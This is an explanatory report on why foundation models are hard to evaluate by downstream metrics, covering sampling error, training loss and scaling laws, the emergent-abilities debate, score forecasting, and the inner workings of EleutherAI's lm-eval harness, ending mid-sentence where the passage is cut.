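# Why it is hard to evaluate foundation models by downstream metrics, and what standard evaluation harnesses can and cannot show

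## What are a downstream metric and an evaluation harness?

A foundation model is an AI model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many different tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A downstream task is any task that someone gives the finished model, as distinct from the objective it was trained on. A downstream metric is a rule for turning the model's outputs on such a task into a number, such as the percentage of exam questions it answers correctly. An evaluation harness is software that runs many such tests on many models through one interface.

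### One model, many uses

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey from Stanford University by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, introduced the term "foundation model". They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished. Someone has to adapt it before it does anything useful, either by training it further on examples of a particular task (fine-tuning) or by giving it instructions in ordinary language (prompting).

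The training objective is usually simple. Google trained its model BERT to guess missing words in sentences. That task has little use on its own, but by 2021 Google's search engine was using BERT as one of its signals. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of a text. Users could then describe a task to GPT-3 in a sentence or two and get a passable result, an ability that, as Bommasani and colleagues note, nobody had trained for or expected. A more worrying example is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions and in doing so picked up detailed features of faces. OpenAI's documentation placed facial recognition outside the model's intended uses, but that did not stop other people from adapting it for the purpose.

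The makers of a foundation model can't list all of its uses, which separates it from a narrow model. If a system only forecasts the weather, its owners can evaluate it almost completely by comparing its forecasts with the actual weather. The border between the two kinds is blurry. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might oversee the most capable models, treats "broad" data and a "wide range" of tasks as too vague for a legal definition. But the chatbots that most people have in mind are clearly foundation models.

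### From a question to a score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley wrote for language models. It covers 57 subjects, and each question has four options. One question is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the right answer is option A, through transporter proteins called GLUT4. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an article from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explains how a question like this is used to score a model.

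Software first turns the test item into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt contains the question, the four lettered options, and the word "Answer:" at the end. On MMLU, evaluators usually put five other questions before the test question, each with its correct answer filled in. These additions, called few-shot examples, show the model what form an answer should take.

The software then splits the prompt into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The model uses this sequence to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A chatbot writes by repeating this step. Each time, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

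A multiple-choice exam can be scored without the model writing any text, though. The Berkeley team's code looks up the probabilities of four tokens, the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.15, C 0.10 and D 0.05, with the remaining 0.30 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. A is the most probable letter, so the item score is 1. If any other letter were the most probable, the score would be 0.

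This procedure is called log-likelihood scoring. It can mark a model correct even when the model's most probable next token is not one of the answer choices. In Hugging Face's example, that token is "Zygote", but the model still gets the point if the correct letter is more probable than the other three, because the code compares only those four letters. Under generative scoring, where the model writes its answer and the software then checks the text, the same model would not get the point. Few-shot examples make such answers less common.

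The metric for MMLU is accuracy, the share of items with a score of 1. Using the Berkeley code, Hugging Face measured an accuracy of 63.6% for Meta's LLaMA-65B and 26.2% for the older GPT-NeoX-20B. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so GPT-NeoX-20B did little better than chance on this test, at least in this format.

A benchmark consists of a fixed set of items, a metric and, ideally, a stated procedure for running them. Some benchmarks are not exams. HumanEval, for example, consists of programming problems, and software checks each answer by running the model's program. The steps are much the same as for an exam: each item is turned into a prompt, the model produces an output, the output is scored, and the item scores are averaged. A benchmark suite is a group of benchmarks reported together.

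Running a suite by hand is tedious because every benchmark has its own files, prompts and marking code. Harnesses automate this work. This report's main example is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by its developers Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), describes its purpose as letting users run any benchmark on any model. The developers deliberately leave the choice of benchmarks to the user, but supply a default way of running each one. Stanford's HELM, another well-known harness, comes with a prescribed set of benchmarks.

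A leaderboard is a public ranking based on such scores or on users' votes. For its Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face ran the lm-eval harness on idle computers in its cluster and published the results as a ranked list.

### How much of a score is luck

If a benchmark had contained other questions, equally hard and on the same subjects, the model would have scored a little higher or lower. This variation is sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool.

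The arithmetic is short. Suppose that a model answers a proportion p of the pool correctly. Its score on one randomly drawn item is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that score is p(1−p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

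standard error = √( p(1−p) / n )

Evaluators don't know the true accuracy, so they use the measured accuracy for p. The measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If evaluators drew many such tests and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The table applies the formula to a model that gets 80% on three benchmarks of different sizes.

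| Benchmark | Items | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 3.1 points | 73.9% to 86.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 500 | 1.8 points | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 5,000 | 0.6 points | 78.9% to 81.1% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because both have errors. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, so for two models near 80% on HumanEval it is about 4.4 points, and a gap of less than 8 or 9 points could be luck. Miller points out that comparing the models question by question gives a smaller standard error, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Even so, many published gaps are too small to mean much. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software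 library for such calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not statistically significant.

The formula also assumes the items are independent, but often they aren't. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Variants of one template differ only in details such as names and numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. A model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others, so the extra variants add little information. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. However, Qiu found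 that tasks from one project have much less in common than variants of one template, and the effect there is milder.

The standard error formula is also unreliable for very small tests. If a model answers all 50 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual intervals tend to be much too narrow below a few hundred items, and recommends other methods. This matters more than it used to, because hard questions for strong models are expensive to write and newer benchmarks are often small.

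All of this concerns only sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of test items. A test with a million items would have almost no sampling error but could still measure the wrong thing.

### Who uses the scores

Researchers who develop training methods are probably the heaviest users. They train a model in two ways, or save copies of it at many points during training, and run the same benchmarks on each version. They care more about the differences between scores, which are often small, than about the scores themselves. A fairly artificial test can serve them well if it takes little compute, gives stable results and shows higher performance when the model gets better. They have trouble identifying the cause of an improvement because, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, a higher score may come from a better foundation model or from a cleverer way of adapting it to the test.

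Developers also use scores to announce models. When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, compared with 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations, the new model took about 40 minutes per task and the old one about 75. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also has a section on performance directly after the introduction. There is nothing wrong with this, but Biderman and colleagues have good reason to call such evaluations "advertisements", because the developer chooses which results to publish, and no one else can check them if it never releases the model.

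Buyers read the same numbers with a particular job in mind. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for companies choosing between the two models, couldn't say which was cheaper, because the cost of a task depends on the prompts, how long the model reasons and the software around it. A buyer also needs to know whether the work is good enough to use, and a relative score is poor evidence of that. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and marked the results as they would mark a colleague's. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A researcher might consider that impressive progress, but an employer would count every one of those tasks as a failure, since a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes. Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models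 in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee.

Officials who judge risk need to know what harm a model could do or help with, including in uses that its developer never advertised. An average score on exam questions has little bearing on that. Bommasani and colleagues warned early on that a result on SuperGLUE, then a popular suite of language tests, might be of little use to policymakers or even mislead them.

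### Three difficulties

Foundation models have many uses and many kinds of user. Anyone judging one by downstream scores therefore has to choose a metric, cover enough of the model's behaviour and combine the results, each of which is harder than it looks.

The choice of metric can change the conclusion about a model even when its answers stay the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question several times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. They averaged 85.8% under a stricter metric, which gives credit for a family only if four tries at each of its four questions all succeed. The single-try score may be enough for someone who chats with a model and can ask again, but a company running a process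 overnight with nobody watching should look at the stricter score.

Coverage is difficult because a benchmark can only contain tasks that somebody thought of and knew how to grade. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often keep to tasks that are easy to grade, and in their trial the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that required judgment. Benchmarks also miss abilities that no one has thought to test. Researchers discovered GPT-3's ability to learn a task from its prompt by exploring the model directly, and Bommasani and colleagues doubt that conventional task-based tests would have revealed it.

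Combining scores means deciding how much each one counts. Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

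## Why not judge a model by its training loss?

A model's training loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Using it to judge models seems to avoid the trouble of choosing a metric, covering enough tasks and combining the scores. Training works by reducing the loss, so software already measures it constantly, and reporting it takes almost no extra computation. Loss can be computed on any text, so nobody has to pick tasks or write questions. It also tends to improve steadily as models grow, while benchmark scores often change erratically.

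### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy. For each token in a text, it takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss on a text of N tokens is the average:

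loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Evaluators generally compute it on text that they kept out of the training data, so that memorised passages don't lower it.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4. A perplexity of k means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among k tokens. But *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on simulating people with language models, warns that perplexities are comparable only within one setup. They depend on the subject of the text and on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions.

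Bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer. It divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes (a plain English letter takes up one byte), and the ln 2 converts the result to bits:

bits per byte = (N × loss) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 2.4. The second model predicts the text better, because its total loss is 480 nats (0.69 bits per byte) and the first model's is 500 (0.72 bits per byte). But the first model has the lower per-token perplexity, 7.4 against 11.0.

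A model can read only so much text at once, so evaluators cut long documents into windows. Biderman and colleagues point out that the usual way of cutting them favours models with longer windows. Many companies don't let customers see their models' token probabilities, so outsiders can't compute the loss of those models.

Developers like loss mainly because they can forecast it. If P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D the number of training tokens, the most common formula for its decline, a scaling law, is

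loss = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

where E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Developers fit the other constants on small models and extrapolate. Even this takes care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the law holds for models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one graphics processor. But they had to try 256 combinations of training settings at each size to estimate it accurately. With only four combinations, no law was visible.

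### What an average over tokens leaves out

Training loss counts every token equally, but a model's usefulness for a task may depend on very few of them. For example, a medical note of 1,000 tokens might give the dose in a single token. If the model's probability for the right dose drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the average loss on the note rises by only about 0.002, which a slight improvement in predicting commas would hide.

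Loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose each token in a text is one of two words. Model A predicts the right word 90% of the time and always gives its prediction a probability of 0.999. Model B predicts the right word 80% of the time and always gives its prediction a probability of 0.8. A's loss is 0.69 and B's is 0.50, because confident mistakes add heavily to A's loss. Choosing the model with the lower loss would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off in general. It also proves that if a model of the standard design predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong at very low perplexity. The proof does not show how common such sequences are.

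Training loss is a good guide to downstream performance when the models being compared were trained on the same data. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On each of 12 tasks, models with the same loss got about the same score, regardless of size or training time. The models also shared an architecture and tokenizer, but those seem to matter less. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the relation between a model's training loss and its loss on downstream tasks depends mostly on the training data, and that even large architecture changes have little effect.

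A researcher who changes the architecture and keeps the data can reasonably go by loss, but someone choosing between training datasets can't. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. At the same loss, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA when the researchers measured loss on text from C4, but the C4 models did better when they measured it on computer code.

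Finished products differ in their data and much else. Developers train them further after the main run, which can change downstream scores substantially with no change in the compute spent on that run (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026). In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text, then compared this ranking with the models' rankings on six hard benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so the loss ranking would tell a buyer little about how the models perform on these benchmarks.

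### Ten tokens in a row

Loss can also fall steadily while a downstream score hardly moves and then rises sharply. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the metric is exact match, which gives a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers entirely right |
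|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.70 per token is a large improvement, but it barely changes the exact-match score. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises that score from about 35% to 90%. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will usually score zero on 100 questions.

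This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. The idea alarmed people who worry about AI safety, because it meant a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

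In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps came from the metrics. They had models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under exact match. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

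A later case fits this explanation well. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that scores across 19 models stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training compute, then rose abruptly. In one group of questions, the last step was a simple division, which hardly counts as an emergent ability. The paper suggests that errors accumulated over the steps.

The choice of metric doesn't seem to explain every jump, though. Du and colleagues found that their models stayed at chance on MMLU until the loss fell to about 2.2. They saw the same pattern when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, which has no threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous metric, the loss on the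 worst-predicted token of each answer.

Smoother metrics can also be less useful in practice. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that on a word-unscrambling task, the number of tokens to be changed correlates poorly with exact match, which is probably what people care about. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so for her the jump from 35% to 90% is real, even if it has a simple mathematical cause. The smoother metric is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model that still scores zero on exact match is improving.

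### Can anyone forecast the score?

A large training run costs millions of dollars, so developers would like to predict its downstream scores from smaller runs. This is hard even for multiple-choice tests, whose scores come directly from token probabilities. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used lm-eval to run five model families on twelve such benchmarks and checked how closely the results on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong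 lowered the share further.

The difficulty comes from the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 gets the point if the three others have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.5. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong answer to each question, and these probabilities fluctuate in ways that don't cancel out over a test.

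Lourie and colleagues (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had been optimistic about forecasting downstream scores from loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the rest, scores were noisy, had no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse at some point. Small changes in setup could also affect whether scores followed a trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's, where the questions had fewer options.

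A team at Apple reached a more hopeful conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments. They skipped loss and fitted accuracy directly to training compute C:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. They then used the smaller runs to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, and were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, forecasting a loss and then converting it to accuracy gave errors about three times as large as predicting accuracy directly, because the errors from the two steps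 compound.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mixture and training recipe fixed and fitted their curves only to runs at least five points above chance. Their formula can therefore help a developer scaling up its own recipe, but it is of little help to an official who wants to know when a model will acquire an ability that no model yet has.

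Work from 2026 improves the forecasts by keeping more of the detail that an average loss discards. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts a model's scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for conventional fitted curves. Patel and colleagues give a model worked solutions by an expert (in their experiments, another AI model) and measure how well it predicts each step, weighting some tokens more than others. A combination of these measures ranked the 18 reasoning models with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. In another experiment, they used roughly the first 6% of a model's training to predict its final scores on ten easier benchmarks, with an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss.

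No single measure was best throughout, and Patel and colleagues did not test open-ended writing or tool use. Their method predicts downstream scores better than loss does, but it needs expert solutions for each task, so someone still has to choose the tasks.

### Cheap versions of expensive tests

Researchers who want to follow a particular skill during training can also simplify the test. Generative scoring is slow because the model must run once for every token it writes. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) turned four generative benchmarks into multiple-choice tests by adding wrong answers. They also tried a still faster version that records only the log-likelihood of the correct answer. They ran all three versions on saved copies of eight models, none larger than about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average correlation with the generative score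 during training, and how many times faster the log-likelihood version ran.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice: correlation | Speed-up | Correct answer only: correlation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.71 | 2× | 0.81 | 6× |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.87 | 13× | −0.58 | 21× |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.87 | 6× | 0.19 | 17× |
| HumanEval (programs, six languages) | 0.86 | 131× | −0.19 | 176× |

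The multiple-choice versions followed the generative scores fairly well. The log-likelihood of the correct answer alone mostly did not, and on TriviaQA it tended to fall as the models got better at the task. That agrees with the finding about wrong options, even though the original TriviaQA has no options. GSM8K was the exception, apparently because its answers include the reasoning. When Hangya and colleagues scored only the final number, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.13.

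They don't suggest giving up the generative tests. They could predict a model's next generative score from its three previous generative scores and the multiple-choice results, with an average error of at most 5.4 points, so a team could run the slow test less often. For HumanEval, this replaces a run of nearly two hours with one of less than a minute.

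## How does EleutherAI's harness turn a model into a score?

Loss can't replace downstream tests, and people often use EleutherAI's lm-eval to run those tests on openly released models. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project's public code repository to August 2020, a few months after GPT-3 came out. EleutherAI originally wanted to compare other models with OpenAI's published GPT-3 results. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), the introduction to the May 2026 version, hundreds of papers have used the harness, and companies such as NVIDIA and Cohere use it internally.

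This version covers more than 60 academic benchmarks, with hundreds of subtasks and variants. Volunteers keep adding tasks and repairing old ones. The release notes for *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) list new tests of Japanese finance and of texts longer than 100,000 tokens. They also list mistakes in older tasks. On RACE, a reading test, the harness had been leaving the body of the question out of the prompt. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, a clean-up step had deleted bracketed expressions from the answers. Anyone who quotes an lm-eval score should therefore also give the version.

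### Tasks and models

The code's two main parts are a Task object, which holds what is specific to a benchmark, and an LM object, which holds what is specific to a model. They exchange only text and probabilities, so people can write a task without knowing which models will run it. Supporting 60 benchmarks on 20 kinds of model software would therefore take 80 pieces of code, instead of a separate program for each of the 1,200 pairs.

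Most tasks are short configuration files. Biderman and colleagues print the one for ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC school science test. It specifies where to find the questions, options and correct answers, a template for the prompt ("Question:", the question itself, then "Answer:"), and the metric. In this version, the harness scores the full text of each option as a possible continuation of the prompt, which doesn't list the options. Researchers call this the cloze format. Changing two lines of the file switches the task to the lettered format that MMLU uses.

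The LM object treats a model and its tokenizer as one system. Running the same model on different software occasionally changes its outputs. EleutherAI uses Hugging Face's library as the reference and provides a script for checking results from vLLM, a faster alternative, against it.

According to *Concepts & Architecture* in EleutherAI's documentation, the harness loads the test items, and the Task object turns each into one or more requests. The LM object answers the requests. Filters then clean up the answers, and a scorer grades them and combines the grades.

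### Three kinds of request

| Request | What the model receives | What comes back | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional log-likelihood | A prompt and a possible continuation | The log-probability of the continuation | Multiple-choice tests |
| Rolling log-likelihood | A whole text | The log-probability of the text | Perplexity, bits per byte |
| Generation | A prompt and one or more stop sequences | The text written before a stop sequence appears | Mathematics, programming, translation |

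A stop sequence is a string such as "Question:", which a model without chat training may produce after its answer as it starts to invent the next test item.

Most multiple-choice tests in lm-eval use conditional log-likelihood. Call the prompt x and a possible answer y, and suppose that y consists of the m tokens y₀ to yₘ₋₁. The log-likelihood of the answer is the sum

log P(y|x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁), for i from 0 to m−1

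If a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.8 given the first, the answer's log-likelihood is ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 ≈ −0.92, which corresponds to a probability of 0.4. Log-likelihoods are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable answers.

To compute this sum, the harness joins the prompt and the answer, drops the last token, and runs the model once on the result. A language model computes a probability distribution for the next token at every position of its input, so one run gives all the probabilities needed for the sum. The last token can be dropped because the sum doesn't include a probability for anything after it. Four answers usually take four runs, but one run is enough if each answer is a single token, such as a letter, because all four probabilities are in the same distribution.

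From the same run, the harness also reports whether every token of the answer was the most probable one at that point. A yes means the model would have written exactly this answer if it had always picked the most probable token.

Tokenizers often attach a space to the word after it, so "A" and " A" are different tokens. If the prompt ended in a space, the answer would start with "A" instead of " A", and that split may be rare in the model's training data. To avoid this, lm-eval moves the space from the end of the prompt to the start of the answer.

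### Four rules for choosing an option

When the options are letters, the harness can simply pick the one with the highest log-likelihood. When they are full answers, their length gets in the way. Every further token adds another negative number to the sum, so long answers tend to lose to short ones. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes four ways to score an option:

- The raw sum is log P(y|x). The harness reports the resulting accuracy as `acc`.
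- The per-token score is log P(y|x) divided by the number of tokens in y.
- The per-byte score is log P(y|x) divided by the number of bytes in y. The harness reports the resulting accuracy as `acc_norm`.
- The mutual information score is log P(y|x) − log P(y), where log P(y) is the log-likelihood of the answer without the question, for instance after the word "Answer:" alone.

An invented question with three options shows how much can depend on the rule.

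| Option | Tokens | Bytes | Raw sum | Per token | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | −2.0 | −2.00 | −0.40 |
| B | 4 | 12 | −4.0 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| C | 3 | 24 | −4.5 | −1.50 | −0.19 |

A has the highest raw sum, B the highest per-token score, and C the highest per-byte score. If C is correct, the model is marked right under `acc_norm` and wrong under `acc`, even though its probabilities are the same. For mutual information, suppose the three log-likelihoods without the question are −2.2, −9.0 and −7.5. The question raises A's log-likelihood by only 0.2, because the model already gives that phrase a high probability without it. The question raises B's by 5.0 and C's by 3.0, so B scores highest.

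The raw sum has the clearest meaning because it gives the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. OpenAI used the per-token score for most tasks when it tested GPT-3, but EleutherAI leaves it out of the harness because, like perplexity, it depends on the tokenizer. Dividing by bytes avoids this dependence. Mutual information corrects for phrases that are common regardless of the question, but it requires running the model an extra time. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 on only three benchmarks, and the only reason it gave was that the results were better.

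Oostermeijer (2026) found in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* that dividing by length frequently overcorrects, creating a bias towards long answers. One likely cause is that the end of a long answer is often easy to predict from its beginning. After "the United States of", the word "America" barely lowers the answer's log-likelihood but adds eight bytes, including the space, to the divisor. Oostermeijer proposes Bayesian accuracy, which starts from an explicit assumption about answer lengths and computes the probability of each option. It needs no extra runs, and it showed less length bias than either `acc` or `acc_norm` across the benchmarks he tried.

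The choice of normalisation may matter little on average. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, 2026) compared evaluation set-ups on 26 small models trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The true quality of these models is unknown, so they looked for set-ups whose scores rise during training, are well above chance, and rank the models in a stable order. Dividing by the number of characters, which is close to dividing by bytes, did better than the other rules in only 55% of comparisons. Mutual information was good at separating models from chance but poor at showing steady progress. The details can still decide a single comparison, since two set-ups that differed in normalisation and four other choices ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders.

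The harness reports both `acc` and `acc_norm` for multiple-choice tasks by default. This means EleutherAI doesn't have to choose between them, but anyone promoting a model can quote whichever score is higher.

### Marking what a model writes

A written answer needs more processing. Suppose that the correct answer to a question about money is 1250, and a model writes "She spends $750, so she has $1,250 left." A strict filter might look for a number after the words "The answer is" and find none, so the model would get no point. A more lenient filter might take the last number, drop the comma, and find a match. EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* explains that a task can send the same output through several filters and report a score for each. A large gap between the strict and lenient scores suggests that the model often produces the right answer but not in the requested format. Biderman and colleagues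 warn that with only one of the scores, it is hard to tell wrong answers from wrong formatting.

The harness has default metrics for multiple-choice tests and perplexity but not for written answers, so the task's author must specify a metric for those. The built-in choices include exact match and several measures of how closely a translation resembles a reference translation. Authors can also supply their own code, for example to run a program the model wrote or to grade an answer with another model.

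A model that picks its words at random may get a question right on one try and wrong on the next, so a task can ask for several tries per item. By default, though, the harness counts only the first. A user who pays for 64 tries and forgets to change this setting gets the score for one. The alternatives are to average over the tries or to estimate the chance of at least one success in k tries, known as pass@k. With n tries, of which c succeeded, the usual estimate is

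pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. If a model solves a problem in 3 of 10 tries, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before the answer, so a filter that searches the whole output might pick up a number from a calculation that the model later abandoned. Since July 2025, users have been able to specify which marker ends the reasoning, and the harness removes the reasoning before scoring. A stop sequence can also appear in the middle of the reasoning and end the output before the model answers. The May 2026 version addresses this for models that run on vLLM.

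Log-likelihood scoring doesn't suit models that reason before answering, because it measures the probability of an answer directly after the prompt, before the model has reasoned. Earlier versions of lm-eval let users switch on reasoning for these tests, but Sutawika and colleagues note that the combination failed silently. Version 0.4.12 no longer allows it. A generative test is fairer for a model that depends on its reasoning. Log-likelihood remains useful for small models and models without instruction training, which may give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones before they can write it in the required form.

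### Error bars and group averages

By default, the harness prints a standard error next to a score, which it estimates by bootstrapping. For a test with 1,000 items, the software draws 1,000 results at random from the model's 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score on this sample and repeats the procedure many times. The standard deviation of these scores is the bootstrapped standard error. For plain accuracy on independent items, it is close to the result of the usual formula. The bootstrap is more useful for metrics without a simple formula for the standard error, including some translation metrics that score a whole set of texts at once.

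Biderman and colleagues state that this error bar covers only sampling error, not the variation from rerunning the same questions with randomly sampled answers or from rewording the prompt. An evaluator has to repeat the test to measure that variation.

Many benchmarks consist of several tasks, and the harness can average their scores in two ways. EleutherAI's *Groups & Benchmarks* gives the example of one subject with 200 questions and another with 50. If a model gets 90% on the larger subject and 50% on the smaller, its average is (180 + 25)/250, or 82%, when every question counts equally (the default), and 70% when every subject counts equally. The choice can shift a model's MMLU score by several percentage points. The official MMLU code counts every question equally.

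The harness can combine task scores only by taking their mean, and all the tasks in a group average must report the same metric. A user who wants an overall score from, say, exam accuracy and translation quality has to devise their own formula.

### Who decides the defaults

Biderman and colleagues call lm-eval "non-opinionated" about what to evaluate, but its defaults express their opinions about how to run a given test. When contributors add a benchmark and have to settle the prompt and other details, they follow an order of priority:

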